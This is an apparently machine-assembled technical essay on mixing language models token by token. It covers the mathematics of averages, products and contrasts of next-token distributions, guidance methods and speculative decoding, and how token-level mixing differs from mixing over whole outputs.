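# Mixing Language Models Token by Token: Effects on Long Tasks and on Alignment

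## What it means to mix two models token by token

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampling routine picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. We can have two models write a single text by running both on the text so far, merging their two lists of probabilities into one, drawing the next token from the merged list, and repeating. The combined system is called a token-level mixture, and the models in it are its members.

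Researchers have built such mixtures to keep toxic language out of a model's output, to give a large model a small model's ability to follow instructions, and to make a model follow its prompt more closely. These mixtures combine models one token at a time, but a correct proof, a working program or a refusal that holds up takes hundreds or thousands of tokens. The merging rule alone does not show whether the mixture behaves over that length as one policy with an identifiable aim, or whether it keeps the safety training of its members.

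### From logits to a policy

Before there are probabilities there are logits, one real number per token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $s$ is the prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far) and $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change $p$, so only the differences between logits matter. Ordinary sampling draws a token from $p$, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely one.

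Reinforcement learning has a name for a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state: a policy. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, spell out how a language model fits the definition. The state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Nothing random happens between states, because the new state is just the old one with the token attached. An end-of-sequence token closes the episode, and in the usual training set-up any reward arrives only there. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

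$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every token-level mixture is therefore a policy. It gives probabilities at each prefix, and these multiply into a valid distribution over complete texts, so the worry about an "incoherent hybrid" must be about something other than whether a policy exists. The same framework also defines the value function, which is the expected final result of continuing from a given prefix. This value depends on which policy continues the text, so the same half-finished derivation can have a much higher value under one model than under another.

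### Averages, products and contrasts

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the members' next-token probabilities after the same prefix. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and a strength $a$ above 0, the main merging rules are:

$$\text{average:}\quad w\,p_1(v) + (1-w)\,p_2(v)$$

$$\text{product:}\quad \frac{p_1(v)^{w}\; p_2(v)^{1-w}}{Z(s)}$$

$$\text{contrast:}\quad \frac{p_1(v)^{1+a}\; p_2(v)^{-a}}{Z(s)}$$

$Z(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one at prefix $s$. The average needs no such correction. For products and contrasts, token-level mixing differs from mixing over whole outputs because it divides by a new $Z(s)$ at every step.

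Statisticians call the average a mixture of experts and the product a product of experts. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places both in one family of generalised means and derives each as the solution to a minimisation problem. The average minimises the weighted sum of the divergences $\mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \Phi)$, where $\Phi$ is the composite. This sum grows large when the composite gives little probability to something a member rates highly, so the average covers everything its members cover. The product minimises the weighted sum of the reverse divergences, $\mathrm{KL}(\Phi \,\|\, p_k)$, which grows large when the composite puts probability where some member puts almost none, so a zero from any one member forces a zero in the product. The paper states the result for complete strings, but the algebra is the same for a single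 token. Averages over models with different vocabularies can be too flat for a confident choice, and *When to Ensemble* (2025) sharpens them by switching to a form of the product, the geometric mean.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that sampling a token from a weighted average of models is the same as picking one model at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and sampling the token from that model alone. The proof is one line of arithmetic. Picking one model avoids running every model at every step, which made their version 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than conventional averaging. The proof also shows that an averaged text is one in which the model supplying the tokens changes at random, possibly at every token.

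The product has a simple form in logits. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that a weighted geometric mean of probabilities equals the softmax of a weighted arithmetic mean of logits, $w z_1 + (1-w) z_2$. A contrast uses the same formula but gives one model a weight above 1 and the other a negative weight. The researchers tried weights of 2, 5 and 10 on an aligned model, with its unaligned predecessor as the second model. In their example with a 7-billion-parameter model, a weight of 10 still produced a refusal to explain credit-card forgery, but the words had begun to run together.

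Guidance multiplies a base model's probabilities by a power of some signal $g$, giving $p(v)\,g(v)^a / Z(s)$. The signal may be a classifier's estimate that the text will have a desired property, a learned score, or a ratio of two models' probabilities. A contrast is the special case where $g = p_1/p_2$ and the base model is $p_1$.

Now take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and two members with opposite favourites.

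| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Member 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Product, equal weights | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Contrast, $p_1^2/p_2$ | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

For the product, the square roots of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06 are 0.245, 0.300 and 0.245, and dividing by their sum of 0.790 gives the row shown. For the contrast, the raw scores are 3.6, 0.3 and 0.017. The average favours A and C, the two members' first choices, while the product gives the highest probability to B, which neither member ranks first. Suppose A opens a proof by induction, C opens a proof by contradiction and B is a neutral phrase such as "Note that", which postpones the choice of method. The next token then commits to a method 70% of the time under the average and 62% of the time under the product. Whether B is a sensible compromise or padding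 depends on what comes after it, which the calculation doesn't take into account.

The contrast exaggerates how member 1 differs from member 2. It can also give a high score to a token that is very unlikely under both members, which the table doesn't show. For example, a fourth token with probability 0.001 under member 1 and 0.000001 under member 2 would have a raw score of 1, more than three times that of B.

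### Four methods and the forms they take

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) came first. It steered a base model (logits $z$) with an "expert" fine-tuned on desirable text ($z^+$) and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on undesirable text ($z^-$), using the logits $z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)$. With GPT-2 Large as the base, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, each at most 20 tokens long, fell from 0.52 to about 0.13. A variant drops the expert and uses $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$, which at $\alpha = 1$ is exactly the contrast in the table. It lowered the chance to 0.19, but perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is under a larger model) rose from about 25 to 52. To exclude implausible tokens, the method first keeps only the base model's most likely tokens, then applies the offset to those.

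Contrastive decoding subtracts a weak model's log-probabilities from a strong one's. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, scored each token by $\log p_{\text{expert}} - \log p_{\text{amateur}}$, using for instance a 13-billion-parameter expert and a 125-million-parameter amateur, reasoning that repetition and topic drift are worse in small models. The weights, +1 and −1, sum to zero, whereas those in the contrast formula above sum to one. As a result, a token scores near zero when both models give it similar probabilities, even if it is clearly correct. After "unic", for example, both models give the ending "orn" a probability near 0.99, so it scores almost zero. In another of their examples, the string "NetMessage" got the highest score even though the expert gave it a probability of only three in a billion. To exclude such tokens, they added a plausibility cutoff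 that admits only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's top choice. The original method does not sample, but uses a search procedure that looks for the continuation with the best total score.

Classifier-free guidance comes from image generation, where Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, combined a diffusion model's estimates with and without its conditioning label. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried it over to text. Both "members" are the same language model, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it:

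$$\hat p(v \mid c) \propto \frac{p(v \mid c)^{\gamma}}{p(v)^{\gamma-1}}$$

At $\gamma = 2$ this is again $p_1^2/p_2$. Replacing the missing prompt with an unwanted one (a "negative prompt") pushes the text away from the unwanted prompt. A small $\gamma$ of 1.5 raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. On arithmetic problems with written-out reasoning, small values helped, but large ones lowered accuracy even though the answers stayed well formatted. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) uses the method to enforce system prompts and adds contrastive decoding's cutoff.

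Proxy tuning applies the DExperts equation to a new purpose. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, took a large untuned model and added the difference that tuning makes in a small one:

$$z_{\text{large}} + (z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

With 7-billion-parameter proxies, this closed on average 88% of the gap between the untuned Llama 2 70B and its official chat version, but results varied widely by task. The composite beat the chat model on open-ended truthfulness questions. On grade-school mathematics, it raised the score from 9.6% to 32.0%, closing only about half the gap to the chat model's 51.8%. The combined models must share a vocabulary, though *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this requirement by working with bytes.

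### Routing, weight merging and speculative decoding

Several neighbouring techniques also involve two models and one text. In routing, exactly one member writes each token and a switch decides which. The switch may be a confidence threshold, as in many of the schemes that *Select to Think* (2026) reduces to a single binary variable, or a learned hidden variable, as in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (2024). An average is routing by a weighted coin. Products and contrasts are not routing of any kind, and the three-token example proves it: both members give B a probability of 0.30, so no switch between them, however clever, can raise it to the product's 0.38. Nor can a switch lift A above 0.60, where the contrast reaches 0.92. (Mixture-of-experts architectures route too, but among components that developers train together inside one network.)

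Merging weights means averaging the parameters of two networks and running the single resulting network. Since a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, the result generally differs from a mixture of the two networks' outputs. Mixing logits doubles the time and memory that decoding needs, and merging avoids this. In the realignment experiments, Liu and colleagues tried merging as a substitute for mixing logits and found that it worked, with some loss in performance.

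Standard speculative decoding uses two models but samples from the distribution of only one, so it is not mixing. A small draft model proposes tokens and the large target model checks them in a batch, which saves time. The rule in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) compares a drafted token's probability under the target, $p$, with its probability under the draft, $q$. The token is accepted if $p$ is at least $q$, and otherwise with probability $p/q$. After a rejection, the replacement is drawn from the part of the target's distribution that exceeds the draft's. Let member 1 be the target and member 2 the draft. Member 2 proposes A with probability 0.10 and B with probability 0.30, and these proposals are always accepted. It proposes C with probability 0.60, but only one in six of those proposals is accepted, which leaves C with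 0.10. The remaining 0.50 is always replaced by A, the only token to which the target gives more probability than the draft does. A therefore ends with 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60, B with 0.30 and C with 0.10, which is exactly member 1's distribution.

The guarantee holds for any draft model, and *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) found no detectable difference from sampling the target alone over about 9,200 tokens from each method. Faster "lossy" variants don't have this guarantee. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that one common relaxation produces exactly $\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$, a token-level average of the large model's distribution $p$ and the draft model's distribution $q$, so anyone who uses it for speed is running a mixture, perhaps without knowing it.

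### What "coherent" can mean

In work on text generation, "coherent" often means little more than staying on topic. The contrastive decoding experiments, for example, measured coherence by the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the continuation. An incorrect proof can score well on that measure. Three stricter meanings of coherence matter for mixtures, and different evidence is relevant to each.

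Mixing two models token by token generally gives a different distribution from mixing them over whole outputs. A whole-output mixture applies the same formula to the probabilities that the models give to complete outputs, then normalises once over all possible outputs. Chan and colleagues call this the global ensemble and the token-by-token version the local ensemble. People who ask for text that both models rate as likely usually have the global ensemble in mind, because they are asking about whole texts rather than individual tokens.

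Coherence can also mean carrying one plan through to success. Conditioning on the shared prefix helps, because once the text has announced a proof by induction, both members will probably continue with induction. But one member may be poor at finishing what the other began. *FutureBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for a small model that gets occasional tokens from a large one. The large model's most probable token may begin a compressed step that the small model cannot complete, when a longer, explicit step would have worked better. A few tokens can decide the outcome. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model along the large model's own solutions. The small model's next token differed only 11% of the time, and only about 5% of all tokens changed the course of the reasoning. But when each model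 worked alone on a competition mathematics benchmark, their final answers differed on 45% of the questions.

The most demanding meaning is that the mixture is the best policy for some combination of goals. This claim is empty unless the goals are stated in advance. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows why. In the standard theory of reward-seeking with a bonus for randomness, the best policy is a softmax over the expected future reward of each action. A language model is already a softmax over its logits, so we can treat the logits as expected future rewards and work backwards to a reward function for which the model is optimal, though that function may be badly behaved. The same construction works for any mixture, including a useless one. A meaningful claim would be that two models, trained on two known rewards, combine into the best policy for a weighted sum of those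 rewards.

A mixture can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an equal-weight average over whole outputs is equivalent to tossing one coin at the start and having the chosen member write everything. It matches a whole-output mixture by definition, and it holds to a plan as well as its members do. But if one member writes insecure code, half the programs come from that member. And for someone who wants code that is both fast and secure, a coin toss between a specialist in speed and a specialist in security is seldom the best policy available.

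## When token-level mixing matches mixing over whole outputs

To see where a token-level product departs from a whole-output product, we can work out which next-token probabilities would reproduce the whole-output version exactly.

### The factor that a token-level product leaves out

Let $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ be the probabilities that the members give to a complete output $y$ after some fixed prompt. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the whole-output product is

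$$\Phi(y) = \frac{p_1(y)^{w}\,p_2(y)^{1-w}}{Z}$$

where the single constant $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs. Suppose the text so far is $s$ and $v$ is a candidate for the next token. The probability of $v$ under $\Phi$ is the total probability of all outputs that begin with $s$ and then $v$, divided by the total for all outputs that begin with $s$. Write $c$ for a possible completion after $v$, up to the end-of-sequence token. Each member's probability for the full text splits into three parts:

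$$p_k(s,v,c) = p_k(s)\; p_k(v \mid s)\; p_k(c \mid s,v)$$

The first part is the same for every candidate $v$, so it cancels. The second doesn't depend on $c$, so it comes outside the sum over completions. This leaves

$$\Phi(v \mid s) \;\propto\; p_1(v \mid s)^{w}\,p_2(v \mid s)^{1-w} \times O(s,v)$$

$$O(s,v) = \sum_c p_1(c \mid s,v)^{w}\,p_2(c \mid s,v)^{1-w}$$

Everything before $O$ is the ordinary token-level product, which leaves out the overlap factor $O$. This factor equals 1 when the members give identical probabilities to every completion, and it falls towards 0 as they put their probability on different completions. A whole-output product therefore gives a token less weight when the members favour different completions after it, even if both give the token itself a high probability.

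The two rules give the same next-token probabilities exactly when the overlap factor is the same for every token that both members allow, because normalisation cancels a factor shared by all candidates. This always holds for the last token of a text, since nothing comes after it. It also holds if the members agree completely about what follows each candidate.

The token-level and whole-output products can also match when the members disagree, provided they disagree equally after every prefix. Suppose that at every step, whatever the prefix, member 1 writes L with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.1, and member 2 does the reverse. For texts of a fixed length, the overlap factor is low but the same on every branch, so the two products match. Both make every sequence of Ls and Rs equally likely, although each member alone writes mostly one letter. A token-level product can therefore match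 the whole-output product exactly and still produce text that resembles neither member's.

The same difference has a simple form for complete outputs. Let $T(y)$ be the probability of $y$ under the token-level product and $Z(s_t)$ the number by which that product divides at the prefix before token $t$. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give the exact relation:

$$\Phi(y) = T(y) \times \frac{\prod_t Z(s_t)}{Z}$$

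With positive weights that sum to one, $Z(s_t)$ is 1 where the members assign the same next-token probabilities and smaller where they differ. The token-level product divides by $Z(s_t)$ at each step, which removes the penalty for disagreement that the whole-output product keeps. The two distributions are equal only if the normalisers multiply to the same constant along every possible output. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this condition for a single model raised to a power.

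### One disagreement, then ten

A small example shows the size of the effect. Two members with equal weights write texts of two tokens, and both choose x or y as the first token with probability 0.5 each. If the first token is x, member 1 gives a and b probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the second token, while member 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the first token is y, both members give a and b probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

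| Output | Member 1 | Member 2 | Token-level product | Whole-output product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x a | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.2500 | 0.1875 |
| x b | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.2500 | 0.1875 |
| y a | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4500 | 0.5625 |
| y b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0500 | 0.0625 |

Both members give x a probability of 0.5 at the first token, so the token-level product also picks x half the time. The overlap factor is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.6$ after x and 1 after y. The exact rule multiplies each token's probability by its overlap factor, which gives $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ for x and $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ for y. The whole-output product therefore picks x with probability $0.3/0.8$, or 37.5%.

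Now suppose the disagreement after x lasts for ten tokens, with the same probabilities each time, while the members still agree after y. The overlap factor after x becomes $0.6^{10}$, about 0.006, and the whole-output product picks x only 0.6% of the time. The token-level product still picks x 50% of the time, because nothing at the first token has changed. It then picks a or b with equal probability at each of the next ten tokens. A typical result has five of each, and both members would give such a text a probability of about three in a million. Half of the token-level product's output therefore consists of texts that neither member would be likely to write.

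Looking a few tokens ahead helps only if the members start to disagree within those tokens. If they agree for twenty tokens after x and then diverge, a sampler that looks ten tokens ahead has no basis for avoiding x. *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of this problem that predates large language models. It compares models that normalise at each decision with models that normalise once over the whole sequence of decisions. For any fixed amount of lookahead in the input, there are cases that models normalising at each decision cannot represent, because they cannot revise an early decision when later input resolves the ambiguity.

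The omission is easiest to see when one "member" is a hard rule that allows some outputs and forbids the rest. The overlap factor is then the share of the model's completions that obey the rule. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) works through three-digit binary strings in which exactly one digit may be 1. If the model gives all strings equal probability, applying the rule to whole strings should produce 001, 010 and 100 a third of the time each. Blocking forbidden digits one step at a time instead produces 100 half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. Both 0 and 1 are allowed as the first digit, so this method picks them equally often, even though two valid strings begin with 0 and only one begins with 1. Weighting the first digit by the overlap factors, 1/2 after 0 and 1/4 after 1, restores the correct two-to-one ratio.

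With real text, the result can be a dead end. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, asked a LLaMA model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. When they blocked tokens one at a time, the model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The token "mortg" was allowed because it has only five letters, but almost everything that normally follows it would make the word too long.

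The whole-output product is not the right target for every task. Its overlap factor measures agreement on exact wording, so it penalises two models that would phrase the same proof differently as heavily as two that disagree about the mathematics. It also favours stopping early, because the end-of-sequence token has nothing after it and so always has an overlap factor of 1. If the normaliser has a geometric mean of 0.99 per token, which is very close agreement, another 500 tokens bring the factor down to about 0.007, which strongly favours a short answer even when the task needs a long derivation.

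### Contrasts turn the effect around

The derivation works for any weights, including the weights $1+a$ and $-a$ of a contrast. For a contrast, the omitted factor is the sum over completions of $p_1(c \mid s,v)^{1+a}\,p_2(c \mid s,v)^{-a}$. This sum is never below 1, and it grows rather than shrinking as the members diverge, with no upper limit.

In the x/y example with $a = 1$, the factor is 1 after y and $0.81/0.1 + 0.01/0.9 \approx 8.1$ after x. A whole-output contrast would pick x 89% of the time if the models disagree on one token after it, and almost always if they disagree on ten. The token-level contrast picks x half the time. Contrasting over whole outputs thus steers the text towards places where the two models differ most, while the token-level version is milder because it exaggerates differences only when the text happens to reach them. The stronger effect may be welcome to someone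 who wants to move away from a toxic model, but it also favors any completion to which the second model assigns almost no probability, even if that completion isn't sensible.

*Lost in Contrast* (2026) writes out the probability of a complete response under a contrastive method for answering questions about images. This probability also includes the normaliser of every prefix, so the normalisers don't cancel when we compare two responses.

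### Why samplers leave the factor out

The overlap factor is a sum over every possible way to finish the text. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of factor for one model raised to a power, where it distinguishes true whole-output sharpening from ordinary low-temperature sampling. They count $|\mathcal V|^n$ terms in the sum for a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal V|$ and $n$ remaining tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 20 remaining tokens, that is $10^{100}$ terms. If the text has no maximum length, as Chan and colleagues assume, the sum has infinitely many terms. A sampler needs a separate sum for each candidate token at every step.

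*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) treats a more general form of this problem, in which a model is combined with any non-negative score on the finished text, such as whether a program passes its tests. Token-by-token sampling is exact if the sampler multiplies each candidate token's probability by the expected score of the texts that could follow it. This expected score is a value function in the sense of reinforcement learning, and is usually intractable to compute exactly.

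Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues prove in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) that the exact correction at one prefix is the average of its values one token later. Computing it backwards from the end of the text would involve far too many prefixes, so they train a network to approximate it. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) instead replaces the language model in this calculation with a simpler model that can sum over all possible continuations exactly and reuse much of the computation from one token to the next. Both approaches only estimate the correction, and the estimates may be inaccurate.

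Another way to correct token-level mixing is to generate several texts with the token-level product, then weight each by the product of its normalisers $Z(s_t)$. The overlap factor depends on tokens not yet written, but the sampler has already computed these normalisers while choosing the tokens. In the two-token x/y example, half the texts begin with x and receive a weight of 0.6, and half begin with y and receive a weight of 1, which gives x its correct 37.5%.

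Lew and colleagues apply this correction to "prompt intersection", which means finding a completion that is likely under several prompts at once. They describe the weights as a form of hindsight, because a text loses weight once it reaches a point where the prompts make different continuations likely. Their method, sequential Monte Carlo, writes several texts in parallel and uses the weights along the way to copy promising texts and drop the others. It approaches the whole-output product as the number of texts grows, but the computation required grows too.

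### How large the gap is between closely related models

Hamidieh and colleagues measured the gap directly. They fine-tuned copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to increase simple text features, such as vocabulary diversity or readability, and combined two, four or eight of these copies at two strengths each. For each of 16 prompts, they sampled 64 responses of up to 96 tokens from the token-level mixture and reweighted the responses by their normalisers.

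The KL divergence between the two distributions rose from 0.62 nats (natural-log units) per response with two members to 2.72 with eight members at the greater strength. The 64 reweighted responses were equivalent to about 34 independent samples at the lowest divergence and only about 7 at the highest. Although the distributions differed, reweighting barely changed the combined reward, by at most 0.03 standardised units.

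The study also compared both versions with the model they were meant to imitate, which was trained directly on the combined reward. The whole-output product was further from this model than the token-level product was in all six settings, significantly so in five. In theory, the whole-output formula is exact, but only if each member is optimal for its own reward. When members are imperfectly trained, applying the formula more faithfully can take the mixture further from the intended result.

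*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) reports a similar outcome on programming problems. Its decoder combines an 8-billion-parameter model's predictions for the answer across several of the model's own reasoning traces. Restoring the omitted normalisers with eight parallel texts led to an average of 2.74 rounds of copying and dropping texts per problem, a sign that the weights had often become unequal. But the correction mostly changed the surface form of the answers and had little effect on task performance.

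Both studies mixed closely related members, either lightly fine-tuned copies of one model or one model given different notes. Models from different developers may disagree much more unevenly. If the divergence that Hamidieh and colleagues measured kept growing at the same rate per token, it would reach between 6 and 28 nats over a 1,000-token response, and reweighting a few dozen samples would be useless. Even a single model under two different prompts can show a clear gap between token-level and whole-output mixing. Chan and colleagues found this with GPT-2, where the token-level product favoured bland phrases that start well under both prompts.

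### Averages depend on the past

For an average, the calculation comes out differently. The whole-output average is $M(y) = w\,p_1(y) + (1-w)\,p_2(y)$. To find its next-token probabilities we again sum over all completions, but now each member's completions enter separately and sum to 1, so the future drops out. The prefix, which cancelled in the product, stays:

$$M(v \mid s) = \omega(s)\,p_1(v \mid s) + \big(1-\omega(s)\big)\,p_2(v \mid s)$$

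$$\omega(s) = \frac{w\,p_1(s)}{w\,p_1(s) + (1-w)\,p_2(s)}$$

This is a token-level average whose weights change as the text grows. A member gains weight when it gave the tokens so far a higher probability than the other member. The formula is Bayes's rule, and $\omega(s)$ is the probability that member 1 generated the text, given that one of the two members generated all of it. Unlike the overlap factor, $\omega(s)$ takes almost no extra compute, because each member's probability for the prefix is a running product of numbers the sampler already has.

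The usual token-level average keeps the weights fixed at $w$ and $1-w$. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, describe both fixed and updated weights as ways of combining forecasters who predict a sequence one item at a time. With updated weights, which they call a Bayesian mixture, the combination concentrates on whichever forecaster has done best. With fixed weights, they write, "all differentiation between the experts based on past performance is forgotten". Fixed weights are useful if different forecasters are good at different times, because any item that one forecaster considers likely always gets a reasonable probability. An early language-modelling paper, *Beyond Word N-Grams*, uses updated weights to combine many tree-shaped models of word sequences, weighting each by how well it predicted the text so far.

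When the mixture writes the text itself, ignoring how well each member predicted the earlier tokens can make the output very different from that of the whole-output average. Suppose member 1 always writes L, member 2 always writes R, and the output is ten tokens long. The equal-weight whole-output average produces ten Ls half the time and ten Rs the other half, so the output is always an unbroken run. Updating the weights after each token gives the same result. The first token is equally likely to be L or R, but after an L, member 2's weight drops to zero because it gave that token zero probability, and every later token is an L. With fixed weights, each token is an independent coin toss, so the chance of an unbroken run is $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, about 0.2%.

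The contrast remains if each member writes its favourite letter with probability 0.9. An unbroken run of ten then appears about 35% of the time under either member alone and under the whole-output average, but still only 0.2% of the time under fixed weights.

These members ignore what is already on the page, and real language models don't. For two members, the difference between the exact next-token probability and the fixed-weight one is

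$$\big(\omega(s) - w\big)\,\big(p_1(v \mid s) - p_2(v \mid s)\big)$$

and it vanishes if either bracket is zero. The first is zero when both members predicted the prefix equally well. The second is zero when they agree about the next token, regardless of which of them would have started the text this way. Suppose the members still disagree about the first letter, but each then repeats the previous letter with probability 0.99. Fixed weights now give an unbroken run of ten 91% of the time, the same as the whole-output average.

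Real models behave this way when they continue a plan that the other member began, and the L/R example then greatly overstates the damage. The example does apply to preferences that the prefix doesn't change, such as a habit of style, a favourite notation or a fixed belief about a fact that the text hasn't yet mentioned. A model may also adopt a plan that it can't finish, as with the compressed steps in *FutureBridge*.

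The whole-output average also blends the members very little, because it is equivalent to picking one member at random at the start and letting it write everything. The token-by-token weights soon reflect that choice. If member 1 is writing, and its log-probability per token exceeds member 2's by an average of 0.05, then after 200 tokens the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of about 22,000, and member 2 has practically no influence on the rest of the text.

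Chan and colleagues show that the expected accuracy of a whole-output average, on any task with right and wrong answers, is the weighted mean of its members' accuracies, so it can't outperform its better member. Their proof covers only averages over complete outputs, and a token-level average can score far above or far below both members. Suppose a task has two one-token steps, member 1 always gets the first right and the second wrong, and member 2 does the opposite. Each member alone scores 0%, and so does their whole-output average, but a token-level average with equal weights gets both steps right 25% of the time. If the task is instead to write ten identical letters, a member that always writes L and one that always writes R each score 100%, but their token-level average with equal weights scores about 0.2%. Token-level averaging with fixed weights therefore helps when the members are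 good at different steps and hurts when success depends on sticking with one choice.

### From the minimum to the maximum

The product and the average are two points on the scale of generalised means, which Chan and colleagues index by one adjustable number, $\tau$:

$$\Phi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, p_k(y)^{\tau}\Big)^{1/\tau}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the average, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 it becomes the product. As $\tau$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum of the members' probabilities, and as $\tau$ goes to plus infinity it becomes the maximum, each rescaled to sum to 1. All the weights must be positive, so the family doesn't include contrasts.

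The divergences that these rules minimise come from another one-parameter family, the α-divergences:

$$D_\alpha(\Phi \parallel p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big(1 - \sum_y \Phi(y)^{\alpha}\,p(y)^{1-\alpha}\Big)$$

We find the best mixture for a given $\alpha$ by minimising the weighted sum of the members' divergences while requiring $\Phi$ to sum to 1. At the minimum, $\Phi(y)^{\alpha-1} \sum_k w_k\,p_k(y)^{1-\alpha}$ must have the same value for every output $y$. Solving for $\Phi(y)$ gives the formula above with $\tau = 1-\alpha$. The problem is strictly convex, so the solution is unique. The product ($\alpha = 1$) and the average ($\alpha = 0$) follow as limits.

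The table lists the main rules in the family and the quantity that each minimises. For the minimum and the maximum, this is the worst value over all members, and for the others it is the weighted sum. The last two columns show the rules applied, with equal weights, to two examples. The first is the earlier vocabulary of A, B and C, where both members gave B a probability of 0.30, and the second is the two-token x/y texts.

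| Rule | $\tau$ | Quantity minimised | Probability of B | Whole-output probability of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $-\infty$ | largest value of $\log(\Phi/p_k)$ | 0.60 | 16.7% |
| Harmonic mean | $-1$ | $\sum (\Phi-p_k)^2/p_k$ | 0.47 | 26.5% |
| Product | $0$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\Phi \parallel p_k)$ | 0.38 | 37.5% |
| Average | $1$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p_k \parallel \Phi)$ | 0.30 | 50.0% |
| Quadratic mean | $2$ | $\sum (p_k-\Phi)^2/\Phi$ | 0.26 | 56.2% |
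| Maximum | $+\infty$ | largest value of $\log(p_k/\Phi)$ | 0.20 | 64.3% |

Rules with $\tau$ at or below 0 favor consensus because, like the product, they exclude an output if any member gives it zero probability. Rules with $\tau$ above 0 favor coverage because, like the average, they exclude an output only if every member does. Chan and colleagues found that the consensus rules did better on most of their benchmarks.

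In the x/y example, every one of these rules picks x half the time when applied token by token, because the members agree about the first token. When the rules are applied to whole outputs, only the average still picks x half the time. The consensus rules pick it less often, and the quadratic mean and the maximum pick it more often, because each member has its own favourite continuation after x and these two rules give both favourites nearly full credit.

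The average and the product are also the only two rules listed here for which the exact next-token formula simplifies. For the average, the sum over possible continuations drops out, and the probability each member assigned to the prefix is enough. For the product, the prefix probabilities cancel, and only the overlap between the members' possible continuations matters. For a minimum or a maximum, neither simplification applies, so the sampler would have to track the probability each member assigned to the text so far and also sum over every possible continuation.

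## How guidance errors grow with length

The overlap factor of a product is an example of a value function. Exact values usually can't be computed, so practical methods estimate them. Generating a long text takes hundreds or thousands of these estimates, and their effect on the text depends on whether their errors cancel, add up or multiply.

### Exact values give the exact distribution

Let $p$ be a base model and $\tau(y)$ a non-negative score for a complete text $y$. The goal is to sample from

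$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\tau(y)}{Z}$$

If the score is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest, this is the base model's distribution restricted to acceptable texts. If $\tau(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ for some reward $r$, it is the policy that best balances high reward against staying close to the base model, where $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away is penalized.

Let $V(s)$ be the expected score if the base model continues from the prefix $s$. Under the target, all texts that begin with $s$ have a total probability of $p(s)V(s)/Z$. Dividing the total for $s$ followed by token $v$ by the total for $s$ gives

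$$\pi^*(v \mid s) = p(v \mid s)\,\frac{V(sv)}{V(s)}$$

$V(s)$ is the same for every candidate token, so to sample exactly at any length, the sampler only has to multiply each token's probability by $V(sv)$, renormalise and draw.

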